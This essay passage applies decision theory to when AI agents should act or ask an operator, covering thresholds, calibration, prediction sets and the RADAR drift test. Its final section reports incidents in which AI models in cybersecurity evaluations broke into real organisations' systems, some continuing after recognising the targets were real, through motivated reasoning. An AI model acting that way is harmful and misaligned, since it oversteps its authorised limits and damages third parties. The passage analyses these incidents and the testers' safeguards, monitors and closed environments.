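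In the server job, for example, let $q$ be the current probability of a change, and suppose the controller can take one more independent alarm reading, which adds 0.5 to its loss. If it acts without the reading, its expected loss is $10q$ for running the job and $3+2q$ for asking the operator. If it takes the reading and asks only on an alarm, its expected loss is $0.5+0.6+5.4q$. It should therefore run the job at once when $q$ is below 0.24, take the reading when $q$ is between 0.24 and 0.56, and ask the operator at once when $q$ is higher.

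Papamarkou and colleagues accept that well-written prompts are often enough when tasks are short and mistakes are easy to correct. They expect explicit probabilities to matter more as tasks grow longer and stakes rise. They also argue that worst-case methods are less suited to deciding whether information is worth obtaining, but that isn't true of every worst-case method. If the controller knows only that $q$ lies between 0.05 and 0.3, the highest expected loss is 3 for running and 2.22 for reading the alarm first, excluding any loss from obtaining the reading. The controller can therefore justify accepting a loss of up to 0.78 to obtain the reading, without settling on one prior.

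A controller can also be overconfident if it treats repeated evidence as independent. Suppose the odds of a change are 3 to 1 and three monitoring tools all report that nothing is wrong. If each report is as informative as an alarm that stays silent and independent of the others, the probability of a change falls to 0.045 and the agent should run the job. But if all three tools read the same log, the second and third reports add no information, and the right probability is 0.43. The controller calculates an expected loss of 0.45 from running the job, but the true expected loss is 4.3, which is more than the loss of 3.9 from asking.

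Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest checking predictions against outcomes, giving each report less weight, modelling the dependence between sources, and handing the decision to a person when the controller's confidence is fragile. In the example, raising each likelihood ratio to the power 1/3 gives exactly the right answer, but if the three tools are independent, the same correction discards most of the evidence. Choosing the right correction requires knowing how the tools get their information, which Bayes' theorem can't provide.

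The proposal comes with examples and design patterns but no working system, so its benefits are untested. Akke and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Letting their agents consult a statistical model did not reliably raise the agents' scores, but those agents made the final choice themselves, whereas Papamarkou and colleagues would leave it to the controller.

### When to stop and ask

The server agent should ask when $q$, its probability that the server has changed given the alarm or the silence, is above 3/8, or 0.375. This threshold depends only on the loss that a needless question adds on an unchanged server, which is 3, and the loss that a justified question prevents on a changed one, which is 5. In general, if these losses are $c$ and $b$, the threshold is $c/(c+b)$. If running on a changed server would destroy data and bring a loss of 100 instead of 10, asking would prevent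 a loss of 95 and the threshold would fall to 0.031. An agent with a fixed threshold of, say, 50% for every action would therefore ask too often about trivial actions and far too rarely about irreversible ones.

The threshold also depends on what the operator does. Simeone notes that when an agent defers, a designer can judge it by the result of the final decision. If tired operators approve most requests without checking, asking on a changed server might lead to a loss of 8 instead of 5. Asking would then save only 2, and the threshold would rise to 0.6. That would be a reason to fix the review process before adjusting the agent.

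To use the threshold, the agent needs calibrated probabilities, which match the observed frequencies. Simeone shows that an agent that sees only a calibrated prediction gets the best average result by treating it as the true probability, though that result may still not be very good. If 20% of servers change, a predictor that always reports 0.2 is perfectly calibrated. An agent that relies on it always runs the job and loses 2 on average, while one that uses the alarm loses 1.68.

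### When the probability cannot be trusted

If the agent has only a range for $q$, it can compare the worst cases of running and asking. Both occur at the upper end of the range, so the agent should ask whenever that end is above 0.375. The earlier formula for the size of such a set also works for a single kind of observation. Suppose the alarm was silent on 20 past jobs and the server had changed on one of them. The observed rate is 0.05, but the upper end at 95% confidence is 0.38, so the agent should ask even when the alarm is silent. With two changes in 40 silent jobs, the observed rate is the same but the upper end is 0.28, so the agent can run the job.

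Another method replaces the probability with a *prediction set*, a list of states that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability, say 90%. The agent then picks the action whose largest possible loss over the list is smallest. If the probability of a change after silence is 6%, the list can be just "unchanged", and the agent runs the job. If the probability after an alarm is 50%, the list must contain both states. Running the job could then lose 10, while asking could lose at most 5, so the agent asks. With the shortest possible lists, the agent asks whenever the probability of a change is above 10%.

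The guarantee holds because the true state is on the list at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the loss can't exceed the worst loss on the list. Simeone also proves a converse. If an agent wants the best result it can guarantee with 90% probability, some prediction set leads to the right action, so using sets doesn't weaken the guarantee it can achieve.

A method called *conformal prediction* can build these sets from past cases, without a trustworthy probability for each state. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all observations. If alarms sound on 32% of jobs and the sets are always right when no alarm sounds, they could be wrong after 31% of alarms and still be right 90% of the time overall. The errors would then fall on the cases where the agent most needs to be right. The guarantee also doesn't account for how bad a miss is, so a designer has to choose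 a much lower miss rate when an action could destroy data.

All of these methods estimate something from past cases, so they stop being reliable if the environment moves away from those cases.

### Testing the decision instead of the shift

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) argue in *Deciding When to Decide* that a decision-maker should monitor whether the current decision is still close to the best one available, rather than take the natural precaution of watching the incoming data and reconsidering the rule when the data change.

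Suppose the agent asks only on an alarm, which is the best rule when 20% of servers have changed. If the share moves, the results are:

| Share of changed servers | Average loss of current rule | Best rule | Gap to best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.68 | Ask only on an alarm | 0 |
| 60% | 3.84 | Ask only on an alarm | 0 |
| 5% | 0.87 | Always run | 0.37 |
| 80% | 4.92 | Always ask | 0.32 |

When the share triples to 60%, the average loss more than doubles and any test for a shift will eventually detect the change, but no other rule would do better. When the share falls to 5%, the rule is no longer the best one, but the average loss goes down, so a monitor that tracks losses would show an improvement.

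Zheng and colleagues' test, called RADAR, estimates the gap directly. They assume that the original decision was optimal for the old conditions and that the form of the objective is known, but that nobody wrote down how the decision maker weighed its parts. The test has three steps:

1. Use the old data to find weights that would make the original decision optimal.
2. With those weights and half of the new data, find the decision that now looks best.
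3. Use the other half of the new data to test whether the old decision is worse than this one by more than a chosen tolerance.

Keeping the halves separate matters because a decision fitted to one set of data tends to look better on that set than it really is.

In one experiment, a shop divides its capacity between clothing, footwear and accessories. In the harmless shift, customers want different clothes but the share of each group stays the same. In the harmful one, the shares change in a way that barely affects the cost of the current decision, although another decision would now be better. For the largest shifts in the published comparison, the tests raised an alarm in these proportions of 50 trials:

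| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Change in the average of the data | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the data | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the cost of the current decision | 6% | 4% |

RADAR missed the harmful shift in about a third of these trials and missed smaller ones more often. Zheng and colleagues warn that the lack of an alarm is not evidence that a decision is still adequate.

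They also applied RADAR to the zones that Atlanta police used from December 2011 to March 2019. It first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a standard test for change raised one at every check from the beginning. The plan that replaced the zones in 2019 cut workload imbalance by 43%, so a better plan existed by then. This is encouraging, but it is one case studied in hindsight. It also doesn't establish that the old plan became inadequate in 2016, because the test rests on the assumption that the plan was optimal to begin with.

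None of these cases involved a language model. RADAR could suit a fixed rule inside an agent, such as the threshold for asking, if the designer can write down the losses and later find out which servers had changed. The tolerance should reflect the cost of replacing the rule. If retesting and approving a new rule cost more than the server agent could save, even the gaps of 0.37 and 0.32 above would not justify replacing it.

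### Tests that reached real systems

RADAR also assumes that someone has data from the new environment and knows where the data came from. In 2026 several agents mistook the environment they were acting in for another one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the test machines access.

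Anthropic's account relies largely on the models' written reasoning:

| Model | What it took the target to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Eventually recognised it as real in every run | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model (one run) | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

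A strong prior that the environment was a test explains part of this. The prompt supported that prior, and realistic details were weak evidence against it because good tests contain them too. If a model gave zero probability to being on the real internet, no evidence could have raised it.

But a high probability of being in a test doesn't by itself justify continuing. Suppose that stopping needlessly in a test causes a loss of 1, and stopping on a real system prevents a loss of 1,000. By the formula for asking, the model should stop once the probability that the system is real exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the model assigns a 99% probability to being in a test, the remaining 1% is about ten times that threshold. Even if the probability that the system is real starts at 1 in 10,000, two independent signs, each ten times as likely on a real system as in a test, would raise it to about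 1%. Beliefs alone can explain the conduct only if the model was nearly certain it was in a test or the evidence of a real system was very weak.

The prior best explains the internal model's behavior. The model found that the system it had entered had no connection to the exercise, inferred that the system was real, and stopped. Anthropic says the model went further before stopping than the company would want.

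Mythos 5 updated badly on evidence about whether it was in a simulation. Early on, it reasoned that if the internet were real, its next step would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026. A real computer would have shown 2026 too, so the date was no evidence of a simulation unless the model was sure that 2026 had not yet come. It never reconsidered, and its actions affected 15 real systems.

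The prior that the target is simulated explains Opus 4.7's behaviour least well. The model continued in all four runs despite recognising that the target was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. That is a belief about what the task permitted, and a model can hold it without thinking that the target is simulated. In its general analysis, Anthropic attributes the decision to continue to this belief, but its description of the incident mentions the belief in only those two runs.

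In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both fit fairly well into Bayesian terms, since motivated reasoning distorts the updating and the willingness to cause harm gives harm too little weight in the loss. At the end of August the company was still investigating how far the models had realised that the internet was real, and planning an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Six runs that nobody designed as an experiment can't settle how much each fault contributed, or whether newer models behave better.

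Anthropic now advises testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. A claim about the environment protects others only if it is true, or if the model updates well when it proves false. An instruction applies whatever the state of the environment, much as Wald's statistician could cap the probability of a deadly error before comparing the remaining rules. Because the model may not obey the instruction, Anthropic also tells testers to verify that the environment is closed and to have a monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds.
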